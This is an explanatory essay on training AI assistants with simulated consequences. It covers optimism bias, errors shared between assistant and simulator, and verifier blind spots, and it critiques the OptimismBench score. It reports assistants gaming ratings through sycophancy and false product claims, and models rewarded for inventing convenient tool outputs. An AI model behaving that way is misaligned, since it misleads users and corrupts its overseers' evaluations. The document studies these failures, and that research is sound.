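# Optimism bias and shared errors between an AI assistant and the model that simulates its consequences

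## How simulated consequences are used to judge an assistant

Language models advise people on purchases, renting, careers and arguments, and their developers need a way to tell good advice from bad. They can judge advice by how good it looks or by what happens to someone who follows it. Real consequences take time to appear and are sometimes harmful, so researchers have begun to use a second language model to predict them. This model is given a situation and an action, and writes what happens next. A rater, often also a language model, uses the prediction to score the advice, and developers use the score to train or test the assistant.

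The assistant being trained or tested is the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses what to do or say in a given situation. The model that predicts what happens next is a *consequence simulator*, which is one kind of *world model*, meaning any model that predicts the result of an action. A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares answers and need not predict anything.

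A simulator's random mistakes tend to average out over many cases, but mistakes in a consistent direction do not. A simulator has an *optimism bias* if it predicts good outcomes more often than they occur. The policy and simulator make a *shared error* when both are wrong about the same thing in the same direction. In either case, training can raise the policy's score without making anyone better off, and no one can tell this from the score alone.

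### How developers make an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting *base model* continues text fluently and has absorbed much of what its sources contained, true and false, but it has not been trained to follow requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages for ChatGPT as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*.

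In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward signal comes from people, who pick the response they prefer from two or more candidates. The Claude Opus 5 system card lists preference selection among the jobs of Anthropic's paid crowd workers. A language model can also pick the response, which costs less.

Developers usually train several models from one base model. *Olmo 3* is a set of models whose training is openly documented in unusual detail. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its 7-billion-parameter base model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens of text, and its "Think" and "Instruct" lines were both trained from that model. Both lines inherit any falsehood the base model learned unless later training corrects it. The Instruct line also learned from about 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, some of them from OpenAI's GPT models,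 and from preference pairs that GPT models had judged. Two assistants from different developers can therefore have learned from some of the same models.

### Why a good rating can go to bad advice

Suppose a tenant's boiler has been broken for weeks and the landlord ignores every message. The tenant asks an assistant whether to withhold the rent to force the repair. The assistant confidently says yes, without conditions. The tenant, who was hoping for this answer, gives it a thumbs-up.

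At that moment nothing has happened yet, and whether the advice was good depends on the landlord and on local law. The housing charity Shelter warns in *Withholding rent for repairs* that a landlord in England can evict a tenant for unpaid rent even if the boiler is broken or the home is unusable. Since 1 May 2026 a private landlord there has needed a reason to evict, and unpaid rent is one. The legal aid organisation LawNY says in *When a Landlord Won't Make Repairs* that withholding rent in New York often leads the landlord to file a nonpayment eviction. The legal publisher Nolo adds that American tenants can withhold rent only in states that specifically allow it. This tenant lives in a place where the landlord may file for eviction.

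The thumbs-up therefore measured the tenant's forecast, which the assistant's own answer had shaped. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. If raters reward the answer that makes them expect a good result, training favours answers that raise expectations.

One experiment used a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. A language model played the customer, who could see few or none of these and had to ask. Because the researchers had written the product table, they could compute each customer's true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something without the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. When ratings were taken at the end of the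 conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. One chatbot, built on Llama-2-7B, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71. In one exchange, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

Real people reacted much as the simulated ones had. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants, half of whom dealt with a model trained on immediate ratings. Their rating of it fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65 after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and their regret rate was 64%. This shows approval reversing once people learn a single hidden fact. However, the study assigned the requirements and generated the replies in advance, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about housing or health.

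OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began rolling it back on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Nobody measured what happened to the people who took the flattering advice, so the episode is evidence about the ratings but not about the outcomes.

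Developers could instead wait and score an assistant on what really happens to its users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to do more of this, for instance by rewarding reduced regret, but they also explain why it is hard. Platforms rarely see what a user did after the conversation. Finding out takes follow-up, and the resulting signal is sparse, noisy and difficult to trace to any one reply. Waiting is also slow when training needs many outcomes. An eviction case can take months, and Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training comparisons for each of their tasks. It would also be unethical for a developer to learn which advice gets tenants evicted by having tenants follow it. A simulator can test the advice in seconds without harming anyone.

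### The loop, step by step

Liang and colleagues call their method hindsight simulation. With the tenant in place of the shopper, one round of it runs as follows.

1. The developer writes or samples a situation: the tenant, the boiler, the unanswered messages, the place where all this happens.
2. The policy gives its advice. For training by comparison, the developer collects two answers, say a confident "yes, withhold" and a duller "keep paying and complain to the council".
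3. A model in the role of the user reads each answer and decides what to do. In the shop it reasoned in writing and then chose one of the three products or none. Here, after the first answer, the tenant stops paying.
4. The consequence simulator takes the situation and the decision and predicts the outcome. It predicts that the landlord, short of money, repairs the flat.
5. A judge, standing in for the user, compares the two interactions with the predicted outcomes in view. Withholding brought a quick repair, so the confident answer wins.
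6. A training algorithm updates the policy so that answers like the winner become more likely. It can do this directly from the pairs, or by way of a separate reward model that has learned to imitate the judge's choices.

Only the fourth step went wrong. The judge's assessment followed correctly from its input and the update worked as intended, yet the policy is now somewhat more likely to tell tenants to stop paying rent.

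*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, writes the simulator's task as a function, ŝ = M(s, a), where s is the current state, a is the action, and ŝ is a description of the state that follows. The formula doesn't specify what s includes. If it includes the whole conversation, the simulator reads the policy's advice before it predicts. If the developer supplies only the facts of the case and the action taken, the simulation is *output-blind*. Liang and colleagues recommend keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, arguing that the policy then has no incentive to distort the prediction.

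The shop's designers had a complete table of the facts and could check afterwards whether a customer had bought the right television. No such table exists for landlords, so a developer who trains on housing advice may have no measure of true utility to compare with the rising ratings.

### One model in several roles

The loop has at least four roles (policy, user, simulator and judge), but one model can fill more than one of them. Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as both the simulated human evaluator and the world model, for assistants from the same Llama family. In a further experiment, the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, simulated the outcomes.

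Some systems give one model several roles. Li and colleagues describe *Simia*, in which a single language model plays user, agent and environment, and which produced over 90,000 artificial transitions from a handful of seed examples. *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to issue a tool call and then write the response that the tool would have returned. The judge during training is a larger model from the same Qwen3 family. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model under training computes both of its own rewards. Each verdict comes from a separate call that cannot see the other verdicts or the answerer's private reasoning. This keeps one judgment from influencing the next, but every call uses the same weights and so shares any errors in them.

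Cost is the reason researchers give most readily for reusing an existing model. Xu and colleagues note that realistic environments are expensive to build and verify, and that a separate simulator is difficult to ground in real environments. Judges cost money too. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge did significantly better than those trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge. A developer who saves money on the judge gets a worse assistant, which makes it tempting to reuse a good model that is already running.

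Frontier developers have another reason to use their own models as judges, because there may be no stronger model available. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude generates training conversations and ranks possible responses, and that this material can be used to train future Claude models. A weaker judge from another company would make different mistakes, but probably more of them.

Using the same model as both assistant and simulator can also reward inaccurate simulation. In EnvACE, every output in a run receives the reward of the whole run, whether the model was acting or playing the environment at the time. An imagined tool response that makes the task easier can therefore earn as much reward as an accurate one. The 8-billion-parameter version still averaged 32.91 over three outside benchmarks, against 28.48 for the model it started from. But those benchmarks test tool use, where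 responses follow fairly regular formats, and the responses of people such as landlords are less regular.

### Three faults behind one wrong prediction

Suppose the tenant's assistant and the simulator come from the same base model. The simulator has predicted a repair when an eviction notice was also plausible. At least three faults could have produced that prediction, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript alone.

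The simulator's error may be a general bias towards good outcomes. A simulator with this bias would predict success whether a tenant withheld rent, complained to the council or asked for a rent reduction (which, as Shelter notes, the landlord can refuse). It would be equally optimistic about job applications and home repairs. Comparing its predictions with actual results over many cases would reveal the bias. How much the bias harms training depends on how evenly it affects different plans. Suppose withholding rent ends well for 30% of tenants and complaining to the council for 60%. A simulator that adds 20 percentage points to both still ranks them correctly. But if it gives almost every plan a 90% chance of success, the judge can't use the predictions to choose between the two and has to rely on something else, such as tone.

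Alternatively, the wording of the advice may have influenced the prediction. If the simulator read the advice, a firm, fluent yes may have made success seem more likely than a hesitant one would have. Familiar phrasing could have the same effect, since a simulator built from the same base model might well have worded the advice similarly. When a model scores text from its own family higher than its quality warrants, this is called *family preference*. A preference for confident text is a separate bias, because models from other families can sound confident too. One can test for the influence of wording by rewriting the advice in another style while keeping the recommended action the same. The landlord never sees the advice, so his predicted behaviour should not change. Output-blind simulation removes the influence of wording entirely, but it does not correct a general bias towards predicting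 good outcomes.

The remaining possibility is that both models hold the same false belief, meaning a claim that a model keeps acting on however the question is worded. For example, the pretraining text may have contained plenty of advice from places where tenants can lawfully withhold rent, but seldom named the place. The assistant would then recommend withholding rent, and the simulator would predict no eviction, because both learned from that text. The prediction would stay the same even if the advice were reworded or hidden. A simulator that is accurate on average could still make this error. Li and colleagues observe that prompting cannot supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks, so asking the simulator to think harder about the landlord is unlikely to help. Giving it the local eviction rules might help, and if the prediction then changes, missing or mistaken knowledge probably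 caused the error.

The assistant and the simulator can also share a pessimistic error. For example, a tenant whose flat has no heating may live in a state that allows rent withholding, but both models wrongly treat withholding as certain to end in eviction. The assistant advises against it, the simulator predicts eviction if the tenant tries it, and the judge rewards the cautious advice. The tenant keeps paying rent for an unheated flat and never learns about the legal remedy.

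## When a simulator counts as an independent check

A developer who asks one model to predict the consequences of another model's advice wants a second opinion. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can provide one even if it is the same model as the assistant. Their argument holds for one sense of independence, but whether the assistant and simulator share errors is a matter of a different sense.

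### What hiding the conversation achieves

To work out what a user's rating measures, let EU(s, z) be the user's expected utility after the conversation, where s is the state of the world, such as the landlord's intentions and the local eviction rules, and z is the user's state of mind, which shapes what the user does next. Nobody knows s for certain, so any estimate of the user's prospects has to average EU over somebody's beliefs about s. The *foresight value* uses the user's beliefs at the end of the conversation, and the *hindsight value* uses the simulator's.

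An assistant can raise the foresight value without changing anything in the world. A confident answer might raise the tenant's estimate of the chance of a repair from 40% to 90%. A simulator that never reads the answer might put the chance at 50%, however the assistant phrases it. With such a simulator, the assistant can raise the predicted outcome only by changing what the tenant does, so Liang and colleagues say it has no incentive to distort the prediction. They think this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its mistakes stay the same whatever the assistant writes.

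In their method, the evaluator considers the conversation alongside the simulated outcome, so persuasive wording can still decide a close comparison. The evaluator may also learn the outcome of only one choice. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a chatbot trained with simulated hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. The $950 machine did have the racks, so the revealed outcome gave the customer no reason to complain.

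Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches ideal feedback as the evaluator sees further ahead. If the reward at each step lies within a range R, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then stopping after N steps misstates the difference between two policies by at most γ^(N+1)·R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The bound covers only the error from ignoring what happens after the cut-off, not any errors the simulator makes before it.

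One of their experiments seems to show that the simulator's accuracy matters little, but it didn't test for false beliefs that both models learned in pretraining. When the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, the trained chatbot reached a true utility of 0.12, against 0.18 with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Both were far above the −0.71 that immediate ratings had produced. The researchers generated the products at random, so neither model could have learned false beliefs about them in pretraining. The models' pretraining data does include a great deal about landlords, some of it wrong, so they could share errors on that subject.

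Hiding the conversation also leaves the assistant with an incentive to recommend whatever the simulator overrates, such as withholding rent, and the assistant can do this without exaggerating anything.

### Two meanings of independence

A simulator has *text independence* if its prediction depends on the situation and the action taken, but not on how the assistant worded its advice. It has *error independence* if it is no more likely to be wrong about a case when the assistant is wrong than when the assistant is right. Output-blind simulation provides text independence but does not improve error independence, because hiding the advice doesn't remove false beliefs that the simulator and the assistant share.

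Neither property guarantees the other. A simulator from an unrelated developer may share few of the assistant's false beliefs, but if it reads the assistant's advice, it may still rate confident advice as more likely to succeed.

For yes-or-no predictions, the cost of correlated errors is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that the policy is wrong about a case, q the probability that the simulator is wrong about it, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. Then

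P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If an outcome can only be good or bad, two wrong predictions are the same prediction, so the simulator misses the policy's error every time both are wrong. With p = q = 0.2 the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Share of the policy's errors that the simulator misses |
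|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 100% |

The simulator is right 80% of the time in every row. A developer who tested only its average accuracy would see no difference between a simulator that catches four in five of the assistant's errors and one that catches none.

A less accurate simulator can therefore catch more of the policy's errors. Suppose the developer can choose between a simulator that is wrong 10% of the time, with ρ = 0.6, and one that is wrong 30% of the time, with ρ = 0. The first misses 46% of the policy's errors and the second misses 30%. But the second also rejects 30% of the policy's correct answers, while the first rejects only 1%. About 10% of the answers that each approves are wrong. So independence can make up for a lot of inaccuracy, but the independent simulator isn't obviously the better choice. These values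 of ρ are illustrative, and how strongly the errors of real models correlate has to be measured.

### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

A constant bias doesn't change rankings, as we saw with the tenant choosing between withholding rent and complaining to the council. If the true success rates are 0.2 and 0.6 and the simulator adds 0.15 to both, the gap is still 0.4. In the standard model of preferences that Liang and colleagues use, the chance that an evaluator prefers one outcome to another depends only on the difference between the outcomes' values, so a constant bias cancels exactly.

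Suppose the simulator is accurate about everything except the misconception it shares with the assistant. It scores withholding at 0.7 and the council at 0.6. This reverses the ranking, so training favours the worse advice. The simulator's average bias may still look small. If it overrates one plan in ten by 0.5 and gets the others right, its average bias is 0.05, a third of the constant bias that did no harm. The assistant is also especially likely to propose the overrated plan, because it has the same misconception.

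Constant optimism does distort the choice when one option has a fixed value. In the shop experiment, buying nothing was always worth 0. Buying a product that had probability c of being the cheapest suitable one, and was otherwise unsuitable, was worth 2c − 1 on average, which is positive only if c is above 0.5. A simulator that adds 0.15 to every probability will make purchases with a true c between 0.35 and 0.5 look better than buying nothing. The tenant's comparable option is to do nothing and keep paying. If a developer scores that option from known facts and simulates the others, constant optimism favours action over inaction. The same bias matters when a developer compares simulated success rates with a fixed standard for release.

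### Programs that fail together

Software engineers had already met the problem of correlated checks by the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical software safer with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides which output to use. Simpler forms were already in use. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways had two for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. The reliability calculations assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

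Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. If someone picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

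where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult.

They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36, or 0.26. Neither coin influences the other, so the extra 0.01 comes entirely from the shared condition.

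Questions about consequences surely vary in difficulty as well. Almost any model can predict that unpaid rent will annoy a landlord, but many may be wrong about the repair rules in a particular state. Two models trained by different companies on different text would therefore still tend to fail on the same questions. Building both from one base model makes their errors even more correlated.

When both error rates equal p, the correlation in the earlier formula is Var(θ)/(p(1−p)), which is 0.04 for the coins. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single coefficient could describe a real system, because the chance of a shared failure varies with the input. The same doubt applies to simulators, since a correlation measured on general knowledge questions may be much lower than the correlation on tenancy law questions.

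Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples show how misleading the independence assumption can be. In one, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, but up to 10% of programs fail on a few of the inputs. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but the true reduction is about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five needed under independence. On any input where more than half of programs fail, adding programs makes the vote worse. Eckhardt and Lee invented the distributions in these examples because hardly any data existed.

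For their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked independently, using the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared each program's 241 outputs per test with those of a heavily tested reference program.

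Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Several of the shared faults seem to come from shared misconceptions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which holds in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that could account for such faults. About half of the faults they found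 involved two or more programs, and in their preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities.

The experiment used one problem and short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other problems. They responded to strong attacks from supporters of N-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

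Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed.

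Voting among several programs helps less when the same model wrote them all. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. These results are for code, where a test suite can check the answers, and results for predictions about people could be better or worse. Still, they make it hard to assume that a simulator from the assistant's own model family will fail independently of it.

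### Asking the same simulator again

A developer who distrusts a single prediction can run the simulator several times and accept the advice only if every run predicts a good outcome. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out how much stricter this is than a single check when the checks share blind spots.

Han corrects a result from Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026), which treats repeated checks as independent. Under that assumption, each check multiplies the odds that a surviving answer is right by the same factor, so reliability quickly approaches 100%. Han instead lets errors differ in how easily they get past the checker. Each wrong answer has its own *latent false-acceptance rate*, α, the chance that any one check approves it. An obvious slip might have an α near 0, and an error based on a shared misconception might have one near 1. The rate is latent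 because a single verdict doesn't reveal it.

Suppose for the moment that the checker approves every correct answer. If a proportion p₀ of answers are correct to begin with, the proportion correct among those that pass k checks is

r = p₀ / (p₀ + (1−p₀)·m),

where m is the average of α^k over all the wrong answers. Han works through a case in which half the answers are correct, the average α is 0.3, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is also 0.3. If every error had an α of exactly 0.3, then m after five checks would be 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. Because α varies, the errors with high values dominate the average, and m is about 0.049, twenty times larger.

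| Checks passed | Correct, if checks were independent | Correct, in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two columns agree after one check and then diverge. The first check approves 30% of wrong answers, and these are disproportionately the ones that fool this checker. The second check therefore approves 51% of them, and the fifth approves 74% of the errors that reach it. A developer who measured one check carefully and extrapolated would expect about one in 400 wrong answers to pass all five checks, but one in 21 would.

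Some errors may fool the checker every time. If they make up a proportion b of all wrong answers, then m can never fall below b, and reliability has a ceiling:

r_max = p₀ / (p₀ + (1−p₀)·b).

With half the answers correct and b = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. If 80% of the assistant's answers were correct and b stayed the same, the ceiling would rise to 0.976. Further runs of the same simulator would not raise it. If the simulator wrongly treats tenants as always able to withhold rent, the landlord will go along with it in all of a hundred runs.

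*Odds Law* describes a related limit that applies even when the checkers differ. If all the checks use the same evidence, they can't do better than the best decision that evidence allows, however many a developer adds. Giving the simulator the local eviction rules helps partly because it adds new evidence, which another run wouldn't do.

Extra checks can reduce reliability when the checker also rejects correct answers. In a second example, Han keeps the same false acceptances but varies the checker's probability of approving each correct answer, with an average of 0.67. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, because few correct answers are clearly right enough to pass every time. If the checks were independent, the same averages would give almost 100%. Han notes that this matters most when the system can't generate a new answer after a rejection.

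All of these numbers come from distributions that Han chose. Han's experiments generate artificial verdicts on 4,000 cases from known rates and test whether the methods recover those rates. With the model fitted to eight verdicts per case, Han predicts 95.4% reliability after five checks, and the true figure is 95.3%. This shows that the mathematics and the estimation work if the model is right. The experiments include no language models, so they don't measure how large a real simulator's blind spots are.

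Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation, as long as the wrong answers are the assistant's own. Other errors would give the wrong figure, because they may not match the checker's blind spots. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han compares a world in which 10% of errors always pass with one in which those errors pass 97% of the time. The ceiling is 0.91 in the first and 1 in the second, but five verdicts per error barely distinguish the two, and clearly distinguishing them takes about fifty.

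If the correlation is high, Han recommends using a different kind of check, such as a model from another family, a software tool or an outside source of facts. The simple model treats all the checks as interchangeable, so it doesn't estimate how much any particular change would help.

### More checkers or more audits

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) uses a simulation to roughly estimate the effects of two remedies. Unlike Han's model, the simulation includes an assistant that learns from the checker's verdicts. The assistant is a small classifier that sorts inputs into ten classes. In a blind region covering 70% of inputs, the checker approves every answer. Elsewhere, it compares the assistant's answer with its own, which is usually better. When the checker rejects an answer, the system delivers the correct one instead and adds it to the assistant's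 training data. Approved answers go out unchanged, and the assistant never trains on corrections to them.

Over eight rounds, the error rate of the delivered answers fell from 33% to about 25% and then stopped falling. The improvement inside the blind region came from lessons the assistant had learned outside it. The checker's estimate of the error rate was 4.6%, so a developer relying on it would have thought the system was nearly finished.

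The first remedy was to use four checkers with different blind regions and reject an answer if any of them objected. This cut the final error rate from 25% to 14% but required four checks per answer. However, Rajput and colleagues placed the four blind regions independently, and the code experiments suggest that the blind regions of real models would overlap more. Four simulators from one family might have nearly the same blind region, in which case the extra checks would help very little.

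The second remedy was to audit a random sample of answers against the truth and train the assistant on the results. Auditing 40% of answers reduced the error rate only to 22%. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to most audits falling outside the checker's blind region, but that is hard to reconcile with a blind region that covers 70% of inputs. The assistant's limited capacity is probably a better explanation, since it was still wrong on 24.8% of inputs even when it trained on every answer with a perfect checker. The audits gave the assistant more to learn from, but they did not block its remaining errors, which an extra checker could do.

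Both figures depend on the artificial set-up, and Rajput and colleagues warn against applying them to real systems. They also point out that, even without sharing the assistant's errors, a checker may approve wrong answers because it is too weak to notice a capable assistant's subtle mistakes. In that case a stronger checker from the same family might help, whereas a shared false belief calls for a different source of information.

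Random audits are far more useful for measuring errors than they were for correcting them. In this simulation, the checker's estimate was wrong by about 20 percentage points. An audit of 200 randomly chosen answers would have put the true error rate at 25%, plus or minus about 6 points. The equivalent for a consequence simulator is to find out what happened to a random sample of the people who followed the advice.

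## Asking models for the chance of success and of failure

Following up real people takes time, so some researchers look for optimism by asking a model for probabilities. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) uses 60 short scenarios, ten each on study, work projects, business, health habits, public policy and everyday life. In one, someone has begun a simple exercise routine at home, three times a week. The first two weeks have gone well, but the person's schedule sometimes changes unpredictably. The model estimates the chance, from 0 to 100, that the person will keep up the routine and, in a separate request, the chance that they won't.

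The two answers ought to add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama measure the departure from this with a score they call Skew:

Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻),

where s⁺ is the answer about success and s⁻ is the answer about failure. They read a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Of the 16 models they tested, from eight developers, 14 came out as optimistic, with scores from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The two pessimists were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

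Each model's score was fairly stable across six languages, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 7.2 points between models in the same language. Skew therefore seems to measure a consistent trait of each model, but its formula gives reason to doubt that the trait is optimism.

### What the score measures

Without the brackets, the formula is s⁺ + s⁻ − 100. Swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged, so a model gets +10 whether it gives success 70 and failure 40 or success 40 and failure 70. Answers of 60 and 60 score +20, although they give both outcomes the same chance. Answers of 80 and 20 score 0, even if only 40% of such plans succeed.

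The paper's own examples have this problem. Its abstract describes a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. Most readers would call that optimistic, but the formula gives a score of −15. In the appendix, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. The score is −8, and Cho and Koshiyama call the response pessimistic.

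It helps to split each pair of answers into two quantities:

a = (s⁺ + s⁻ − 100)/2

t = (s⁺ + 100 − s⁻)/2

If the model inflates both answers by the same amount a, and t is the chance of success without that inflation, then the answers are s⁺ = t + a and s⁻ = 100 − t + a. Skew is therefore 2a, regardless of t. Optimism is the difference between t and the real success rate, so it can't be measured for invented scenarios, which have no real rate.

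Skew comes closer to measuring a *yes-bias*, a tendency to give a high probability to whatever the question asks about. Cho and Koshiyama report the average success answer and the average failure answer for six models, taken from a smaller pilot run whose scores differ slightly from the main ones. The last column below is t, calculated from those averages.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Implied chance of success |
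|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Skew varies by 21 points across these models, but the implied chance of success varies by only five points. Three of the five supposed optimists rate failure as more likely than success. Two of them, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, give success a lower implied chance than the supposed pessimist, Sonnet 4.6, does.

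So the data are mostly evidence of yes-bias, though Sonnet has the opposite bias and rates both outcomes below 50. Cho and Koshiyama recognize this in GPT-5.4-mini, calling its result "joint inflation, not directional optimism", but they still list the model as optimistic. They have released all the responses, so anyone could repeat the calculation for the other ten models. Their comparisons of base models with chat versions use the same score, so they need the same check.

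Cho and Koshiyama also say that Sonnet underestimates opportunities, because its success answers average 6.6 points below 50 while its failure answers are nearly accurate. They assume that the true success rate is 50%, which the study doesn't establish. If 43% of such plans succeeded, Sonnet's success answers would be about right, its failure answers would be about 8 points too low, and the model would be slightly optimistic overall.

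A yes-bias can still do harm in a simulator. On average, GPT-5.4 gives a 54% chance of success when asked about success, but its answers about failure imply 44.5%. A developer who asks only whether a plan will work gets the higher figure. Asking both questions and calculating t removes the difference, but requires a second call.

### What the controls add

Fifteen further items stated the odds, including one about a fair die and another about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, so Skew was zero. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias appears only when a model has to estimate a probability. That seems right, but a yes-bias would also disappear on these items, since a model given the 25% figure doesn't need to guess the answer to either question.

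They also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 (rounded). They compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10.0 and say that the warning removed about a third of the bias. But the mean estimate and Skew are different quantities. If the answers about success and failure had each fallen by 3.6 points, Skew would have fallen by 7.2. If the model had followed the warning properly, by lowering its success answers and raising its failure answers by the same amount, Skew wouldn't have changed.

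The largest effects came from adding one sentence to a scenario. A favourable sentence, such as one saying that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The difference between the two was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet. Some movement is reasonable because the sentence contains evidence about the student, but judging whether 20 points is too much would require known outcomes.

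Cho and Koshiyama changed the task in a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. GPT-5.4 scored −37.4 when it rated how strongly it would recommend acting and not acting, and +21.1 when it rated the significance of the opportunities and the risks. The opportunity and risk ratings need not add up to 100, because a situation can contain both large opportunities and large risks. Still, the pilot shows that a model's answers to one kind of question do not reliably predict its answers to another.

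### Yes-bias in other tests

Other studies have found that one model's answers to separate questions are often inconsistent. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests a model that returns its decisions as probabilities. When asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of three labels that together covered every possibility, the model gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Two ways of wording the opposite of a statement also gave probabilities 0.06 apart. That is 6 points on the *OptimismBench* scale, more than the whole score of several models, so the choice between "fails" and "does not pass" could matter.

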